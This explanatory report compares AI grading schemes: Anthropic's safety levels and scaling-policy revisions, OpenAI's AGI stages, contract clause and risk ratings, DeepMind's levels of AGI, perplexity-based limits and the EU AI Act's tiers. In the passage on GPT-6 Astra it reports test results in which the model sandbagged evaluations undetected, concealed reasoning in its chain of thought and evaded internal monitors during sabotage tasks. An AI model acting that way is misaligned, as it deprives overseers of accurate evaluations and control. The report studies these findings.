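Reporters quickly treated the level of the safeguards as a rating of the model. On 23 May 2025 Axios reported that Anthropic had classified Opus 4 as Level 3 on a four-point scale, which it said meant significantly higher risk. Anthropic had restricted the term "ASL" to safeguards seven months earlier. It also had no finished four-point scale, because it had left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined.

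On 22 May, TechCrunch correctly described ASL-3 as a set of safeguards. It also said Anthropic reserved them for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, which is how the company had defined an ASL-3 *model* in 2023. A reader would naturally conclude that Anthropic had put Opus 4 in that category. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, was more accurate when he told TIME that Anthropic wasn't certain the model was dangerous but couldn't rule it out.

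The misreading also appeared on a website for software buyers after Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* referred to "ASL classifications" and said that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 for models that "met" its weapons thresholds, without mentioning that the activation was a precaution.

Anthropic's own wording encouraged this misreading. When the company activated the safeguards, it wrote about "ruling out ASL-3 risks", although under its definition ASLs no longer applied to risks.

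A higher level also doesn't mean a safer product. In October 2025 Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under ASL-2 and described it as its safest model yet by one automated measure of misbehaviour. Haiku had the lower level because it was less capable of helping with weapons. Reading the level as a measure of danger would be more accurate, but only for weapons. Other companies' models have no ASL, which doesn't mean they are less capable or less well guarded.

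These examples show that the misreading occurred where buyers and the public would see it, but they are too few to show how common it was.

### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

The two highest thresholds in the old policy were "CBRN-4" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), for models that could substantially help states' weapons programmes, and "AI R&D-5", for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Karnofsky wrote that people generally understood these thresholds to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or restricting it enough to have a similar effect.

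Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", and Karnofsky saw little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. His account is valuable because few insiders describe a reason to understate a grade so openly. But he was also arguing for a policy without these consequences, and the pressure was one of his main reasons.

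The activation of ASL-3 is evidence of Anthropic's caution. The company accepted extra work, and filters that sometimes block harmless requests, without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. The policy helped because it required the company to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. But Anthropic found that it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and a company may be less cautious when caution requires a pause of several years.

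Anthropic's "AI R&D-4" threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have placed a moderate burden on Anthropic, which would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which gave readers much of the information the threshold was meant to produce.

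Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4. The timing looks convenient, because the company no longer had to decide whether its next model had reached that threshold. But Karnofsky had been pressing for a new policy for about a year, and there was a good case for removing a rule that nobody could apply with confidence.

### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the ASLs only as names for safeguards already in use. The company found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid". The policy now sets out what a developer should be able to argue, for example that using or stealing its model will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The WHO made a similar change in 2020, when it moved from numbered levels to risk assessment.

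The new policy leaves more to judgement than a list of controls would, so the quality of a risk assessment depends on who makes it. Anthropic acknowledged that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate, preferably across the whole industry. Until then, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision about its own models.

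The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the industry. Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons, but it now only recommends protection against theft by the most capable states. It promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or if all the relevant competitors have stronger protection than it does. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

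Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company will grade itself on. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports that describe what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. The reports explain why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. They cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any that carry out large-scale research autonomously.

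A Risk Report is harder to use as a label than "ASL-3" because its conclusion takes paragraphs to state. Readers are therefore less likely to mistake strong safeguards for low danger, but busy customers and legislators are also less likely to read it.

### The dispute over the pause

Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to stop training or releasing models if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic gave three main reasons: the evidence about risk was too ambiguous to persuade other people, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet the highest requirements. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. It also argued that if careful developers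 paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

Karnofsky was more enthusiastic about the change than the official announcement. He believes public goals work best when ambitious but achievable. ASL-3 pushed many departments to work together on blocking jailbreaks, and he thinks Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. ASL-4, by contrast, seemed "daunting and abstract", and staff could either pursue long shots or make small improvements and hope for more time. He also doubts that any leading AI company would pause alone for long because of such a policy, so he sees little loss in admitting this.

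Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, recalls in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he argued many people had relied on the broken promises when making important decisions. The 2023 launch announcement supports his reading, because Anthropic wrote there that its system of levels "implicitly requires" it to temporarily stop training stronger models whenever its safety work could not keep up.

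The press also treated the commitment as firm. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a "binary trigger", under which the company would stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. This overstates the requirement, which was for adequate safeguards rather than certainty.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI at first reacted rather negatively, mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks might weaken theirs without adding anything in return. They became more positive on closer reading, since Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard and no other leading company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. They preferred an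 honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they thought it could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

The commitment had always contained an escape clause, so Williams and Freund were less troubled than others by its loss, but the clause had become broader. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. People who relied on the first version had good reason to see the commitment as nearly unconditional, while those who joined or praised the company after October 2024 had less reason to. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that the promise was binding, and that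 Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

### A threshold for doubled progress

Version 3.0 left one threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic has revised its definition twice. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what those people cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

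The second way requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI abilities improving at double the normal rate. In the company's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubled progress fits two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

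The baseline is also demanding. Progress must be at least twice as fast as both the best sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly to research and the rate it would expect without that contribution. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools kept it at its normal level, the tools would have doubled the pace expected without them, yet the threshold would not be met. Anthropic made this explicit in July 2026 because it wants to detect when AI-driven progress starts to accelerate itself, whereas a steady pace might continue without accelerating. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

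In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had accelerated by a factor of less than two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but the policy attaches consequences to only one side of that gap.

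On 5 November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy's threshold sounds similar, but it compares progress with a period before AI contributed much, not with the previous year. Ajeya Cotra compared METR's public findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

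Outsiders can't easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, and it also means the evidence for the policy's most important threshold may be the hardest to publish.

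### The announcement to investors

Anthropic's formal decision came in the documents for its share offering. On 26 October 2026 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared the three filings and, writing two days after the last one, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

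Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the decision was about a trend rather than a particular model. But a customer who saw only one statement could easily get the wrong idea about the other.

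It is reasonable to let a company base decisions on expectations, because test results show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, and a company that waits for them will act late. But outsiders then have to trust a forecast. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

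Meeting the threshold does not trigger ASL-4 or require a general pause. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to examine its models' behaviour systematically and to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug-bounty participants combined. The old AI R&D-5 threshold was very similar, and according to Karnofsky it would have required security that the company could not achieve without slowing down severely.

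Karnofsky had predicted that a company would find it easier to be honest about risk once its conclusions no longer had unreasonable consequences. Anthropic declared the threshold met less than nine months after it removed those consequences, while its evaluators were still divided about the summer's models. The timing fits his prediction but does not confirm it, because the models had improved in the meantime, and a company selling shares can face legal action if it hides an important fact from investors. Some investors may also have welcomed the news that Anthropic's research was speeding up.

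The declaration may yet have one firm consequence, an external review of Anthropic's next Risk Report. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they receive all the text that it can legally share. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the automated research threshold, but the November decision was about the company's rate of progress and named no model. Whether the next report needs a review therefore depends on how Anthropic interprets its definition. In the November filing, it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

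## OpenAI's capability stages, AGI contract clause and risk ratings

OpenAI has used three kinds of grade, which measure largely different things. From 2019 its agreement with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In 2024 it introduced five stages to track its progress towards AGI. It also uses its Preparedness Framework to rate models' dangerous abilities and decide which safeguards they need. A model could be at the second of the five stages, rated "High" in biology and far from AGI under the contract at the same time.

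### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind had already proposed a more careful scale. In "Levels of AGI" (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues replaced the question of whether a system is AGI with a series of levels, an approach that *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares to the SAE driving levels. They graded performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, separately from generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A system is either narrow or general, while its performance has six levels:

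| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a narrow virtuoso. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that general systems of around 2024 had reached only Level 1, or "Emerging AGI".

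To reach a level, a general system has to meet that level's standard on most tasks. Suppose a model beats 95% of skilled adults at 60 out of 100 tasks, 55% of them at another 30, and only 20% at the last 10. It is clearly Competent, because it beats the median skilled adult at 90 tasks. Whether it is also Expert depends on whether 60 out of 100 counts as "most", and on who chose the tasks. Morris and colleagues left the choice of tests to later work, so two honest assessors could put the same model at different levels.

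Other researchers thought two categories of generality were too few. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) added a middle category, "broad", for systems that handle diverse tasks in several fields.

"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale, which starts at 0, with no AI, and rises through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to an agent that works by itself. This scale is closer to J3016 than the performance levels are, because it describes how people and machines divide the work. Better performance makes more autonomy possible, but people can choose to allow less. For example, a doctor could use a superhuman diagnostic program only as a consultant.

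Keeping the scales separate avoids a confusion that the driving levels cause. The hypothetical campus shuttle described earlier would be narrow and highly autonomous, while the supervised car that can drive on most roads would be far more skilled but less autonomous.

### Five stages from chatbots to organisations

OpenAI's own scale is a single list. The company showed it to employees on 9 July 2024 and planned to share it with investors later, according to PYMNTS. The second column below follows the internal document as Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) describes it, and the third follows PYMNTS. Both articles relied on Bloomberg's reporting.

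| Stage | In OpenAI's document | As PYMNTS explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Talks with people |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Spends several days acting for a user |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Develops innovations |
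| 5. Organizations | AI that can do an organisation's work | The same |

OpenAI placed itself at Level 1 at the time and thought that it was approaching Level 2.

The stages measure different things. The first is a way of communicating, the second a level of skill and the third a degree of autonomy. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was helping researchers design drugs in 2024. It arguably met the document's definition of Level 4, but it didn't meet Level 1 because it can't hold a conversation. People don't follow the order either, since many employees can act on someone's behalf for days but can't solve problems at doctoral level.

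The order of the levels may still describe the route OpenAI expected its own products to take, and it was reasonable as a plan for one company. It works less well as a measure of progress for investors. Under the short definition of an agent, a company can move from Level 2 to Level 3 by making its models more reliable over long tasks, or only by letting them use a web browser.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes the stages as a way to track progress *towards* AGI and asks in the headline where AGI itself is on the scale. Axios described them as five levels *of* AGI, which would make every chatbot a kind of AGI already. The difference mattered because OpenAI's obligations to its largest investor depended on when it reached AGI.

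### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Under the original arrangement, Microsoft could license the technology OpenAI developed before AGI, but not AGI itself, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. Excluding AGI made sense for a company controlled by a nonprofit whose mission was for AGI to benefit all of humanity, because it left the commercial partner with no claim on AGI.

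But the definition was too loose for a contract worth billions of dollars. Goldman quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Fortune (2025) later paraphrased it as performing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human. Adding "cognitive" removes plumbing, nursing and bricklaying from the test, and matching people is easier than outperforming them. The paraphrase has no legal force, but the two versions could easily give dates for AGI that are years apart.

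In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a more concrete definition, under which AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The agreement was not public, and this account comes from a report by The Information, quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI.

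Unlike general intelligence, profits can be counted, but the reported test was whether the systems had the *ability* to generate the money, so someone would still have had to make a forecast. The test also had little to do with how general the systems' abilities were. A narrow program that discovered several successful drugs might pass, while a system that could do any office job might fail because competitors had driven the price of such work to almost nothing.

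Fortune reports that until October 2025, only OpenAI could decide whether it had reached AGI. Declaring AGI could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights, so OpenAI had a reason to overstate its progress, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. When the companies renegotiated, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that counted as AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI.

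OpenAI would still share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although OpenAI said it would spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, the models would be subject to limits on computing power.

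The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but the definition remained vague. The announcement included only one brief sentence on verification, which TechRadar reproduces, and the companies did not publish the test the experts would apply. The panel might have handled an obvious case well. But if a model had outperformed lawyers and programmers yet been unable to manage a long project, the experts would have had to decide what the contract meant as well as what the model could do, and one company would have lost a great deal of money.

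On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI mentioned neither AGI nor the panel there, and The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone.

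| Period | How the companies would determine AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board decides | Microsoft's licence |
| From 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's rights |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Revenue payments and research rights |
| From April 2026 | No test | Nothing announced; payments and the licence have end dates |

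The two companies had a capability grade in their contract for almost seven years before they replaced it with dates and a cap. This lock-in was mild because both sides could see that the term was a problem and, unlike a legislature, they needed only each other's consent to remove it.

The change made OpenAI's income easier to predict, but it gave up the clause's original purpose, which was the nonprofit's wish to keep AGI out of a single investor's hands. Microsoft's licence now depends on a date rather than on whether a system is AGI, so it will presumably cover a system that OpenAI builds in 2029, even if everyone agrees that the system is AGI.

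### From four risk ratings to two

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI scored each area before and after mitigations, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. It could release a model only if the model scored Medium or lower after mitigation, and could keep developing it only if it scored High or lower.

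OpenAI's overall risk rating for a model was its highest rating in any area. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it rated the model Medium overall because of persuasion, although it rated the other three areas Low. Using the highest rating is sounder than averaging, for the same reason that engineers don't average the readiness of a spacecraft's parts. But the overall rating alone did not show whether the concern was political articles or nuclear weapons.

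In April 2025 OpenAI removed the Low and Medium ratings from its Preparedness Framework, along with the separate scores before and after mitigation. The framework also stopped tracking persuasion, which had been responsible for GPT-4o's rating. It now covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is rated High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could create entirely new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

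| Edition | What the rating covers | Rule for High | Rule for Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The model before mitigation, then again after it | No release if still High after mitigation | No further development if still Critical after mitigation |
| 2025 | What the model can do | Adequate safeguards before release | Adequate safeguards during development as well |

The new rating measures only a model's capabilities, so better safeguards cannot lower it. A model with dangerous abilities and effective safeguards, which might have gone on sale as "Medium" under the old rules, is now still rated "High" or "Critical" when it reaches customers. That rating looks alarming, but it does not mean that OpenAI has ignored the danger.

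The score after mitigation was more relevant to customers because it described the product on sale. But it could more easily understate the risk, because OpenAI had to judge how well its own safeguards worked, and a new jailbreak could suddenly make a model rated Medium behave like one rated High. Assessing the model's ability separately from its safeguards is more honest, but the public sees a rating only for ability and has to read a much longer document to learn whether the safeguards are adequate.

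The 2025 edition also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than its competitor's. Anthropic's policy has a similar clause, so in both cases requirements that appear to depend only on a model's abilities can also depend on what competitors do.

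OpenAI first used the High rating in July 2025, as a precaution. It applied the biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards on similar reasoning two months earlier.

### Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company began to suspect in August 2026 that Astra warranted a Critical rating for cybersecurity, after a few days of tests showed large advances in programming and hacking. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

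A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra met the first description, provided it had the right tools and access.

Inside the company, OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted its saved copies and monitored everything it did, including its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces while working. Staff could use a new version only after it passed an alignment evaluation. For customers, OpenAI added monitoring whenever the model uses tools, and trained it to resist jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

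OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted its dangerous cybersecurity ability. Before the release, OpenAI said a group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. At launch, other customers could use Astra for defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

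This followed the framework, which allows a company to release a Critical model if the safeguards are adequate. The framework also requires safeguards during development, but OpenAI learned about Astra's abilities by testing a model that already existed, so the extra protection could begin only after part of the development was over. A company can avoid this only by predicting a model's abilities before training it, or by protecting every new model as though it might be Critical.

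OpenAI's tests of the safeguards gave mixed results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers instructed it to underperform in evaluations, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

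These were adversarial tests, and OpenAI did not find that Astra tended to do such things without instructions. The tests still show that sandbagging, which OpenAI's framework anticipates, could make a low rating unreliable. High ratings don't have this problem, so the tests give little reason to doubt Astra's high rating.

Trade publications presented the grade differently. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) correctly called it a capability threshold and explained the restrictions. Android Central called it a "threat level", which suggests a judgement about how dangerous the released product is. The same article described the safeguards, which gave readers enough information to correct that impression, but a reader who saw only the phrase would have mistaken a capability grade for a hazard grade.

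OpenAI also rated the later GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that both versions had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, and said this supported the rating. The network had no active defenders and the models' safeguards were off, so the result is good evidence of what the models can do, which the rating measures, but not of what an ordinary customer could make them do.

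Few of the self-assigned grades described so far have had such a direct outside check. The two models share a rating but may still differ in capability, because Critical is the top of the scale and any improvement beyond it does not change the rating. Android Central reported that the first Astra had scored 100% on one hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym, so only ExploitGym can measure an improvement in a successor.

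Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines Critical Capability Levels as abilities that could raise the risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. Google calls all of these thresholds "critical", while OpenAI uses the word only for the higher of its two ratings, so a headline that a model is "critical" could mean quite different things at the two companies. Google sets separate thresholds for areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and automated AI research, and reviews the safety case before releasing a model that reaches one. It also sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning, and in 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the one for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. Such a warning gives a company some time to prepare, which OpenAI had little of in August 2026, but only if abilities improve gradually enough for a model to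 land between the two thresholds.

### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that needs much less judgement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors where the company stands.

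In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −log₂ *p* bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives the correct token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in three cases, its losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, the average is 2, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. The model is then on average as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens.

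Pachocki suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which they would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

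Constantin also quotes OpenAI's description of perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ", a phrase that is easy to misread. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, and most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, especially from training models to reason. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's perplexity, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed most of the progress that people noticed.

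Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made this his first objection. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's own figures. But loss ignores *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and receive rewards for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples, with Anthropic's internal scores for overall capability:

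| OpenAI models | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection was that companies could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a model never produces the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

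A company could also use a subtler method and build the understatement into the model itself. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a test contain some rare feature, and the company trains its model to give each of them a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Those tokens would add about 0.01 × 100 = 1 bit to the average loss, which would roughly double the perplexity. Larsen and colleagues think that auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, but that it may be unclear whether some changes count as cheating.

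Honest companies could also get scores that aren't comparable, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each needing 1,000 bits. If the first divides the passage into 500 tokens, its average loss is 2 bits per token and its perplexity is 4. If the second divides it into 400 longer tokens, its average loss is 2.5 bits per token and its perplexity is about 5.7. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test texts.

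Kaplan's third objection, that limiting pretraining could make the remaining progress more dangerous, is harder to address. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

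Larsen and colleagues, who want AI development to slow down, supported the proposal if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worried that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit barred them from using, so a company that later broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. But they thought even a flawed limit could gain time, and that companies could improve it later. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and proposed using other measurements with it, so Kaplan's criticism applies most strongly to a limit based on perplexity alone.

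Kaplan would also measure the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are much closer to the dangers the limits are meant to prevent, but they are harder to measure. Anthropic and METR could estimate the speedup only roughly, whereas a company can calculate its pretraining loss to several decimal places.

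## Risk tiers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is law in 27 countries, and authorities can fine companies that break it. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, can rewrite their own thresholds, and both have done so. The Act mostly grades AI by what people use it for, whereas the two companies grade their models by what they can do. For the most powerful general models, the Act also grades capability, based largely on how much computation went into training them.

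### What the articles say

Article 5 bans certain practices outright, such as building face-recognition databases from photographs scraped from the internet. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine of them. The newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers AI that creates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

Article 6 defines *high-risk* systems, which companies may sell if they meet strict requirements. A system can be high-risk because existing EU product law requires an outside assessment of it, or of a product in which it is a safety component. Many medical devices need such an assessment. A system can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. The *provider*, usually the company that develops the system and sells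 it under its own name, must manage the risks, check the training data and keep technical records, among other duties.

Under Article 50, people must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, and providers of AI that generates text, images or sound must mark the output as artificial.

Articles 51 to 55 cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Every provider must document its models. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act imposes almost no duties for systems that none of these articles cover.

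### The pyramid and the legal text

Most introductions to the Act show a pyramid with four layers: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The Commission displays the pyramid under the statement that the Act "defines 4 levels of risk". The image's web address suggests it dates from 2021, when the Commission proposed the law. No article of the Act sets out these four levels. "Limited risk" is the Commission's label for systems covered by the duties in Article 50.

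*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues that limited risk isn't a separate level, and counts only three levels: unacceptable, high and minimal. This count fits the text better, because a pyramid puts each system in only one layer, while Article 50's transparency duties also apply to high-risk systems. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also make clear that it is a machine.

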